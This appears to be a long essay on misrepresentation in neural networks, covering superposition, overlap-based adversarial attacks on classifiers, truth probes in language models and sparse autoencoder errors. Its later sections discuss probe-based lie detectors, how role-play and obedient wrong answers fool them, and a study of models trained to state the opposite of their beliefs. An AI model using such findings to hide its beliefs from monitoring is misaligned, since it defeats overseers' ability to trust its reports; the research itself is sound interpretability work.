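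The overlap *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they are at right angles, so without superposition the score would equal *aⱼ*. Any difference between the score and *aⱼ* is interference.

### Five properties in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of properties into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When five properties shared two dimensions and each was present in only 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon after training.

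Suppose the five properties, in order around the pentagon, are dog, bicycle, piano, lighthouse and umbrella. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. Each property has a detector that fires if that property's score is above 0.5.

| In the picture | Dog score | Bicycle score | Umbrella score | Piano score | Lighthouse score |
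|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| bicycle | 0.309 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| bicycle and umbrella | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A bicycle alone raises the dog score to 0.309, which is too low to pass the threshold. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained filtered out low scores in a similar way, by subtracting a small amount from each score and setting negative results to zero. But a bicycle and an umbrella together raise the dog score to 0.618, so the dog detector fires although there is no dog. The bicycle and umbrella detectors do not fire, because each object lowers the other's score by 0.809.

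The detector either means "dog" and is wrong about this picture (the error reading), or means "dog, or both a bicycle and an umbrella" and is right (the disjunctive reading). Anyone who takes the disjunctive reading must then explain why the bicycle detector is silent when there is a bicycle. Five of the ten possible pairs cause the same problem, because any two properties that aren't neighbours silence their own detectors and fire the one between them. To avoid all these errors, we would have to change the content we assign to each of the five detectors.

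### Does it matter that the pair is rare?

Suppose each property appears independently in 5% of pictures, always at full strength. The dog detector fires with a dog present in about 4.5% of all pictures and without one in about 0.2%. On the error reading, about 95% of its firings are therefore correct. If each property appears in 1% of pictures, 99% of its firings are correct.

These percentages alone don't support the error reading, since the disjunctive content still fits more of the firings. But the rarity of false firings at the pair helps explain why the overlap survives training. According to Elhage and colleagues, training balances the benefit of representing another property against the harm from interference. The false firings are part of that harm, but they add little to it because they are rare.

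The dog detector's response to a bicycle with an umbrella never helps it to detect dogs. The response is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes, so Neander's theory should agree with Millikan's that the detector means "dog". Theories of function disagreed about the content of the water unit in the bird classifier, where the response usually helped.

This argument would be weaker if the pair had never appeared in training, as it was when the bird classifier's training set had no mismatched pictures. A function theorist could still say that the pair played no part in producing the detector. But the error reading has better support if the pair appeared occasionally and raised the network's training error when it did.

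Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes rarity into account. They multiply the overlap of two directions by how often the properties occur together and by the average product of their strengths when they do. For the bicycle and the umbrella, this gives −0.809 × 0.0025 × 1, or about −0.002. If the two never occurred together, the result would be 0, even if their directions overlapped heavily. The measure is useful for estimating how much interference matters on average, but it can be near zero even when there is complete failure on the few pictures that show both.

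### What later layers can tell

The bicycle and umbrella arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.618 exactly along the dog direction. A dog at strength 0.618, perhaps one half hidden behind a sofa, would produce the same activation. If dogs can appear at that strength, no later layer can distinguish the two pictures.

Suppose the later layers write captions, and a high dog score makes the words "lead" and "bark" more likely. This improves the caption only if there is a dog, which again favours "dog" on a theory like Millikan's. A defender of the disjunctive reading could place the error in the later layers, for treating the pair as a dog, as with BERT and the verb-like noun. But the later layers can't do better, because nothing in the activation distinguishes the pair from a half-hidden dog. Treating a firing as a sign of a dog is also reasonable when 95% of firings come with one.

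If dogs always had a strength of 1, the later layers could do better, because a score of 0.618 with no other detector firing would be a reliable sign of the pair. If a later layer used it that way, a score of 0.618 would plausibly mean "a bicycle and an umbrella" in that network. So how later layers use the score can favour either reading, and a researcher could check which by setting the score to various values and seeing how the captions change.

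### Overlap that helps

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest removing one property's effect on another and checking whether the network's error rises, to find out whether the effect is only a by-product of overlap. They describe effects that come only from overlap as "essentially noise", which doesn't help the network and may harm it. When they trained two toy networks from different random starting weights, only the useful effects agreed between the networks.

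In the example with 5% frequencies, removing the effect of bicycles on the dog score would prevent about 214 false firings per 100,000 pictures and lose about one correct firing, so the detector works better without that effect. The test is harder to run on a real model, because the effect passes through weights that other properties share, and a large model has far too many pairs of properties to test one by one. Olah and colleagues also describe their results as very preliminary.

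Other overlaps help the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress lists of the common words in Wikipedia passages. The word "December" raised the score for "Christmas", which made the network more accurate because the two words often occur together. This helpful overlap was most prominent when the network had very few dimensions, or when training kept its weights small.

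If the "Christmas" score rises on a passage that mentions December but not Christmas, the rise is more than a side effect, because training favoured it, as it favoured the response to water. One could say that the network treats December as evidence of Christmas and is sometimes wrong, or that the score means something broader, such as "a passage about that time of year". The argument from function therefore supports calling the firings for the bicycle and the umbrella errors, but not every firing that overlap causes.

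### If dogs no longer fired the detector

Fodor's asymmetric dependence requires that the pair fire the detector only because dogs do, and not the reverse. A researcher could test this by changing the detector's weights or threshold. Whatever the weights are, the pair's score is 0.618 times the score of a full-strength dog. So any such change that stops dogs from firing the detector also stops the pair, unless the threshold is negative, in which case the detector would fire at a blank picture. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops only the pair.

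This result is better for Fodor than the one from the dog detector with four inputs, where lowering a single weight stopped the detector firing for dogs but not for foxes. But it holds only if the researcher changes the network after the crowded layer. If the researcher instead changes how earlier layers encode dogs, so that the dog direction is at a right angle to the one the detector measures, dogs will score 0. The bicycle and umbrella directions will be unchanged, so a bicycle and an umbrella together will still score 0.618 and make the detector fire.

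Strong causes are a problem here too, as exaggerated dogs were for the detector with four inputs. If a bicycle and an umbrella could each appear at strength 2, together they would give a dog score of 1.236. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would stop the detector from firing for ordinary dogs but not for this pair, so the firings for dogs would seem to depend on the firings for the pair.

### Attacks that use the overlap

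An attacker can make the dog detector fire without putting a bicycle in the picture. Suppose 100 properties each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, and invisible changes to the pixels activate each of them at strength 0.11. Each activation is too weak to fire that property's own detector, if we ignore the overlaps among the 100 properties. Together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.55 to the dog score, which is enough to fire the dog detector. Natural pictures hardly ever activate so many unrelated properties in the right combination.

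Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task where they could calculate the right answer after every change to the input. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer while the right answer stays the same.

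They proved that the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to

*vᵢ* · (*v*_target − *v*_current).

For example, suppose an attacker wants the five-property network to output "dog" instead of "bicycle". For every 0.69 units of dog evidence the attacker adds and 0.69 units of bicycle evidence they remove, they should add 1.12 units of umbrella evidence and remove 1.12 units of piano evidence. The largest changes are to properties unrelated to the choice between a dog and a bicycle.

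A standard search method found attacks that closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

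The attacks also transferred between networks that had arranged their directions in similar ways. When evidence for the classes varied independently, networks trained from different starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the classes were linked in a circle, so that each tended to appear with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

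This weakens an argument for the disjunctive reading of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by saying that different networks learn the same predictive patterns, and Crawford and colleagues counted an alteration as a bug only if it hardly affected other networks. If networks can share an arrangement of directions, an alteration might fool all of them without containing a pattern that predicts the label. But the 98% result doesn't prove that this happens, because the classes in that experiment were correlated, so evidence for one may have helped to predict another.

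### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in the class scores with the changes predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original class and the target class, because any successful attack changes those two scores in the expected way.

The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with ten classes in two dimensions and 0.16 with ten classes in ten dimensions. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". In a classifier without a narrow layer, stronger pressure to keep the weights small reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

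These results show that overlap shapes the attacks, but not that it is the main reason they succeed. The classifiers were almost as easy to fool with ten dimensions as with two. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.1% on ordinary pictures and 13.8% under attack, compared with 57.6% and 11.5% with two. Overlap in earlier layers might explain this, or the attacks might exploit something else when the last layer has enough dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

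### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack and whether training against attacks reduces superposition. They trained toy networks to compress 100 properties into 20 units and then recover them. As they made the properties rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and generally became easier to attack. New networks trained partly on attacked inputs were harder to attack and had less superposition, with about half as much overlap on average in the pair of networks they compared.

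Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, or measure it exactly, because nobody has a full list of the properties it encodes. Gorton and Lewis therefore studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders. These reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions of the network more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacked pictures activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures. A simpler, one-step attack barely changed the number of active features.

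We would expect the larger number of features if attacks work by activating many overlapping properties, but other kinds of attack might activate many features too. The reconstruction result is also indirect, and a later study found mixed results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many dimensions a layer would need to encode its features without interference. Training on attacked pictures lowered this number in small networks with hard tasks but raised it in large networks with easy ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and grew up to fourfold in deep ones.

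So a network can become harder to attack while encoding more properties in the same space. This counts against the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. Interference could still be a cause of attacks, because two networks with equally many properties per dimension can arrange them differently, and some arrangements may be safer than others. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open.

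### Could overlap explain the relabelling experiment?

If an attack works through overlap, an altered picture of a dog needn't contain any pattern that goes with cats. If it contains none, the "cat" output is false even if it means "a cat or the cat pattern", which supports the error reading. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is evidence against this. Networks trained only on altered pictures with wrong labels learned to recognise real cats, so the alterations seem to have contained something useful.

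Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the alterations because they contain interfering combinations of useful properties. They explain this in only one line, but the five-property example shows how it could work. Suppose someone alters pictures so that those labelled "dog" contain slightly more bicycle and umbrella, and slightly less piano and lighthouse. Dogs are no more common under the label "dog" than under any other, and the other four labels work the same way.

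A new network with five dimensions can learn the exact rule in these pictures, that bicycles and umbrellas go with "dog" and dogs don't. It would label a real dog "bicycle" or "umbrella". A new network with only two dimensions can't represent that rule. Its closest approximation, measured by squared error in the weights, gives a real dog a score of 0.6 for "dog" and about 0.19 for each neighbour, so it labels the dog correctly even though nothing in its training pictures predicted that label.

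This suggests an experiment on the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues:

1. Attack a crowded network without changing the evidence for the target class. This avoids the leak that Goh found, where an alteration contains faint traces of the target itself.
2. Choose the targets at random, and relabel each altered input with its target.
3. Train some new networks with fewer dimensions than classes and others with a dimension for each class.
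4. Test all of them on ordinary inputs with the right labels.

If the alterations contain evidence that predicts the target class, both kinds of network should learn from it. If the alterations work only through overlap, only the crowded networks should do better than guessing. The original inputs should vary independently, so that evidence for one class isn't also evidence for another.

The same comparison would be harder with photographs, because widening one layer leaves the overlap in the others. Nakkiran's experiment doesn't show whether the networks share a pattern or an arrangement of directions, because a method that avoids alterations affecting other networks would exclude both. A researcher could look for alterations that fool many crowded networks but no roomy ones, and then see which new networks can learn from them. If only crowded networks could learn from them, the relabelling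 experiment would no longer be good evidence that the altered pictures contain a real cat pattern.

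## A direction for truth in a language model: whose error is it

In the five-property example, we knew which direction corresponded to dogs. In a real language model, researchers have to find the directions first, and their methods are also fallible. A surprising reading may therefore come from an error in the method rather than in the network.

Several groups have trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. If such a probe classifies a false statement as true, the model may have misrepresented the statement as true, or the probe may have misclassified the model's representation of it.

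### The first truth probes

When a language model has just written "The sun orbits the Earth", the best continuation is often to say that this is an old misconception. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that the model's activations should therefore reflect whether the sentence was true. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. In OPT-6.7b, which had the lower average, accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities.

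Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a single direction was enough to separate true statements from false ones. They averaged a model's activations for simple true statements, did the same for false ones, and used the direction between the two averages as a probe. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

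They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a list of statements marked TRUE or FALSE, ending with an unmarked one, and shifted its activations along the direction at the end of the last statement. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model marks a false statement TRUE as confidently as it marks a true one, or the reverse). In the model with 13 billion parameters, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true statements look false.

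### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for another model, LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, which they had left out of the training, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes scored only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that gave the same reading with or without "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. Negation therefore changed some of the readings, but it did not reliably reverse them as it reverses a statement's truth.

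Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences, much as a water background correlates with waterbirds in photographs.

They had no more success with a method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, which needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. The resulting probes met this condition but were only 50% to 57% accurate, because most had learned to detect the negation. In the last layer, they gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97, and statements with it 0.04. The condition can't single out truth, because many other properties also belong to exactly one statement in each pair.

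### Do newer models do better?

Larger models handle negation better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes beat guessing on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures to the models, not the probes, although a probe can beat guessing and still often score a false statement above a true one.

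How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

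Probes still failed under other changes. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each simple fact, the direction they found was almost at a right angle to the earlier one. So a model may have no single truth direction.

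### What else could the direction mean?

A probe can do well on simple facts by finding a direction for some other property that usually goes with truth. Any such property is a rival candidate for what the direction represents, and it leaves out some truths, includes some falsehoods, or both.

| Rival content | A truth it leaves out | A falsehood it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| widely asserted | Tiztoutine is in Morocco | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon |
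| likely to come next | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France |
| true, and without "not" | Paris is not in Japan | none |
| true or widely asserted | none | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon |
| follows the instructions | a right answer in the wrong format | a wrong answer in the right format |

The direction might represent how likely text is to come next, rather than whether it is true. Llama 2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", so a likely negated sentence can be false. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text with likely and unlikely endings that made no factual claims. It classified Spanish translations well, because the true ones are also the likely ones, but it did worse than chance on some statements where likelihood and truth diverge. The probes trained on facts had therefore found more than likelihood.

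Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they couldn't distinguish truth from what is widely asserted. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.75, so the activations carry some information about which popular claims are false. But a probe trained only on simple facts, without misconceptions, might still classify the Great Wall statement as true.

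*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in some past era from other falsehoods. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is evidence against interpreting the truth direction as "believed at some time", but not against interpreting it as "widely asserted today".

Obscure truths make a harder test, because the model may not know them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If so, a low score for the statement about Tiztoutine might show only that the model had nothing to recall. A fair test would use obscure truths that the model gets right when asked.

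A direction that seems to represent "true" might instead represent "true or widely asserted". Only popular falsehoods can distinguish the two, and mistakes in the labels may even favour the second. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, one training set labels "Humans have five senses" as true, and a probe does better on such items if it tracks common belief.

A theory of function doesn't settle what the state represents either. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a toy model on texts in which true statements occur together and false ones occur together. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones because this helped it predict later words. Training therefore favoured a state that tracks truth, but the same training history would also fit a state that means "this text is reliable". The two contents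 would differ for a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate encyclopaedia, because the text would be reliable even though the sentence was false.

### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Probes intended as lie detectors often track obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as a helpful assistant and in 15 roles that deny the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly as the assistant. They placed the assistant's answer and the role's answer after the same role-play prompt, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by the prompt alone.

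Other tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or made it the only one that followed the instructions. For example, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of three probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role-play prompt | False answer more likely | False answer follows instructions |
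|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an AUROC of 0.07, the probe trained on plain statements gave the obedient wrong answer a higher score than the disobedient right one about 93% of the time. The last probe in the table is a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on questions whose obedient and true answers differ, much as putting the birds on new backgrounds separated waterbirds from water. But other properties that nobody has identified may also mislead a probe. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect when the false answer was the likely or the obedient one, but its AUROC was 0.17 after the role-play prompt.

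When a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie, because it contradicts what the model maintains as the assistant. This standard is sensible for protecting users, but it comes from the researchers. A probe that classifies the sentence as true could be reading a state that means "what this character believes", and that state would be correct. The new probe's results show that the activations still carry the facts during the role-play, but not that the model uses them.

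### Three explanations of a wrong reading

Suppose a truth probe gives a high score to "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". The model may have misrepresented the sentence as true. Or the activation may represent something else, such as that "Earth", "orbit" and "Sun" belong together. In that case the activation is correct, and later layers still have to account for the negation. Or the probe may have found a direction that later layers don't use.

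To help choose between these explanations, a researcher could shift the activation towards the low end of the probe's scale and ask the model whether the sentence is correct.

| Explanation | The model's answer before the shift | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| the model misrepresents the sentence | "yes" | it accepts the sentence less readily |
| the state means "these words belong together" | probably "no" | it accepts the sentence more readily |
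| the model doesn't use the direction | either | little or none |

The shift has opposite effects under the first two explanations because weakening the link between the Earth and the Sun makes it more plausible that one doesn't orbit the other. This test can distinguish truth from contents that "not" affects differently. It wouldn't distinguish "true" from "true or widely asserted", just as Harding's test wouldn't distinguish "verb" from "verb or verb-like noun".

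The reversed readings in the early layers of Llama fit the second explanation best. If those layers already represented truth, the model would have been wrong about nearly every negated sentence and then corrected itself a few layers later. More plausibly, the early layers represent which words go together, and only later layers represent truth. This remains an inference, because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's answers.

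An accurate probe can also misidentify what a model represents. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but these forecasts aren't the uncle's opinions, and he will keep buying shares based on his own. Likewise, a probe can make good predictions from information in the activations, whether or not the model uses the information that way.

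Marks and Tegmark found something similar when they compared their probe, a simple line between averages, with logistic regression, a standard method that looks for the best dividing line. The two probes were about equally accurate, but on the intervention test in the smaller model, the direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for the line between averages.

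A constructed example shows why this can happen. Let a true statement differ from a false one by (1, 0), and let an unrelated property have the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads along (1, 0) picks up interference from the unrelated property. A probe that reads along (0.8, −0.6) may classify statements better, because its direction is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8) and so avoids the interference. To give a false statement the same score as a true one on this second probe, a researcher who shifts the activation along the probe's direction has to add (0.64, −0.48). If later layers read along (1, 0), they register only 64% of the normal difference. The effect can therefore be weak because the probe's direction differs from the one later layers read, even if the model does use information about truth.

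A strong effect also doesn't show that the direction means "true". The direction that Marks and Tegmark learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test, although it was a poor guide to truth. They ran the test on Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. Repeating it on negated sentences, where the two diverge, would be more informative.

Sometimes a model may have no clear state for a probe to misread. Haller and colleagues added typos to statements, changed the word order and translated them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. The probes still got worse as the wording became less familiar, even for questions the model answered correctly in a standard test. Each probe had learned from the altered wording, so the decline didn't come from using a direction that suited only the original. The information may have been missing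 or harder to extract.

The reverse seems to have happened in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. The models' written reasoning confirmed the hidden beliefs, but every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. The error therefore looks more likely to be in the detectors than in the models. Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study selected beliefs visible in that reasoning.

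### The feature that misses "short"

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, so they can't inherit a researcher's mistaken labels, but they introduce errors of their own. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation *h* as a sum of features, each with a direction *dᵢ* of length 1 and a strength *fᵢ* that is never negative. Training reduces

‖*h* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes active features, which keeps most of them inactive on any one input.

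This penalty can cause feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* in 2024. They studied features for the first letters of words and compared them with probes trained on the same letters. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to fire on words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead.

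The formula shows why training can favour this. Suppose "short" produces an activation with strength 1 along a direction for "starts with S" and strength 1 along a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Two separate features can reconstruct the activation exactly, with a total strength of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can do the same with a strength of only 1.41. Using that feature and leaving the S feature inactive therefore lowers the penalty by 29%, and the reconstruction is still exact.

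In this example, the model has made no mistake about "short". Its activation extends as far along the S direction as for any other S-word, and a good probe for the first letter would detect that. If the model had failed to represent the S, the probe would miss it too, and the model would probably give the wrong letter when asked. "Starts with S but isn't 'short'" accurately describes when the autoencoder's feature fires, but we don't need to attribute that content to any state of the model.

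### A feature for dogs and bicycles

The same three explanations apply when a feature responds to unrelated things. Suppose one feature fires at both dogs and bicycles.

The autoencoder may have combined two states that the model represents separately. Suppose the directions for dogs and bicycles overlap by 0.309, like neighbours in the pentagon, and the two are equally common but never appear together. Suppose also that the autoencoder has only one feature left for both. If the feature points in the dog direction, it reconstructs dogs perfectly but leaves a squared error of 0.90 for bicycles. If it points halfway between the two directions, it leaves an error of 0.35 for each, or 0.69 in total. The halfway direction is therefore better unless the penalty for firing is heavy.

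A larger autoencoder would have room for separate features, but if it splits a feature, that doesn't prove the model had two states. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A large enough autoencoder might learn nine features, one for every coloured shape, when the model has only six. With no limit on size, it could learn a feature for every example in the data.

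Alternatively, the state may really have disjunctive content. A reader in the online debate *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them. Three units that are each on or off can distinguish seven things this way, with each unit firing for four of them. A unit that fires for a submarine has not made an error, because the network identifies the submarine from the combination of all three units.

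Or the feature may reflect a dog detector that is sometimes wrong. If bicycles make it fire and the model's captions then mention leads and barking, the firing is more plausibly an error. As with "waltzes", someone could still attribute the error to the later layers, because they treat every firing as a dog. But that explanation is much less convincing here than for the three-unit code, where the later layers successfully use the firings at unrelated things.

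To choose among these explanations, a researcher has to look at how the network uses the state. One reader's comment on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes features found by their local statistics from features found by their effect on the whole computation. Sparse autoencoders of this kind use only the statistics. The DeepMind researcher found that relying on these alone can mislead. In small models that had to match verbs with nouns, some features served to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

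Even a real error in one unit needn't be an error by the model. Another reader of the debate notes that later parts of a network may correct a cat detector's mistakes. This reader suggests training toy models in which a noisy signal makes an imperfect detector the best one available. Researchers would then know in advance which firings were errors, and could check whether their methods classified them as errors.

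### Is it enough for a label to predict what the model does?

One participant in the online debate thinks that interpretability researchers can ignore error "by the model's own lights" because their job is to find out what a model does. On this view, no meaning is the right one, and labels need only account for the model's behaviour. If a state responds to horses and to cows at night, and later layers treat both alike, a label that covers both is fine. A second participant takes a similar view of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and thinks that saying what the feature is about means predicting what will happen if somebody removes or amplifies it.

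This policy is reasonable for some people, such as the engineer who will never retrain the network with the missing face unit. It also discourages researchers from dismissing every inconvenient firing as an error.

But this policy can easily miss a distinction that lie detection needs. Suppose two models both write that the Moon landing was faked, one because it has the facts wrong and the other because it is playing a conspiracy theorist. A label such as "fires before a claim that the landing was fake" predicts the sentence equally well in both models, but it doesn't indicate which one would give the right answer under another prompt.

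A defender could reply that the label should predict behaviour under every prompt, and then the two models would need different labels. I think that is right, but nobody can try every prompt, so researchers have to predict the untested cases from the tested ones. "It represents the claim as false but asserts it anyway" is a useful hypothesis because researchers can infer from it that the model will give the right answer when it stops playing the role. They could not infer this from a list of the occasions on which a state has fired.

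The policy also gives no reason to ignore the instrument's errors. "Starts with S but isn't 'short'" perfectly predicts when the autoencoder's feature will fire, but someone who took it as a description of the model would expect the model to get the first letter of "short" wrong.
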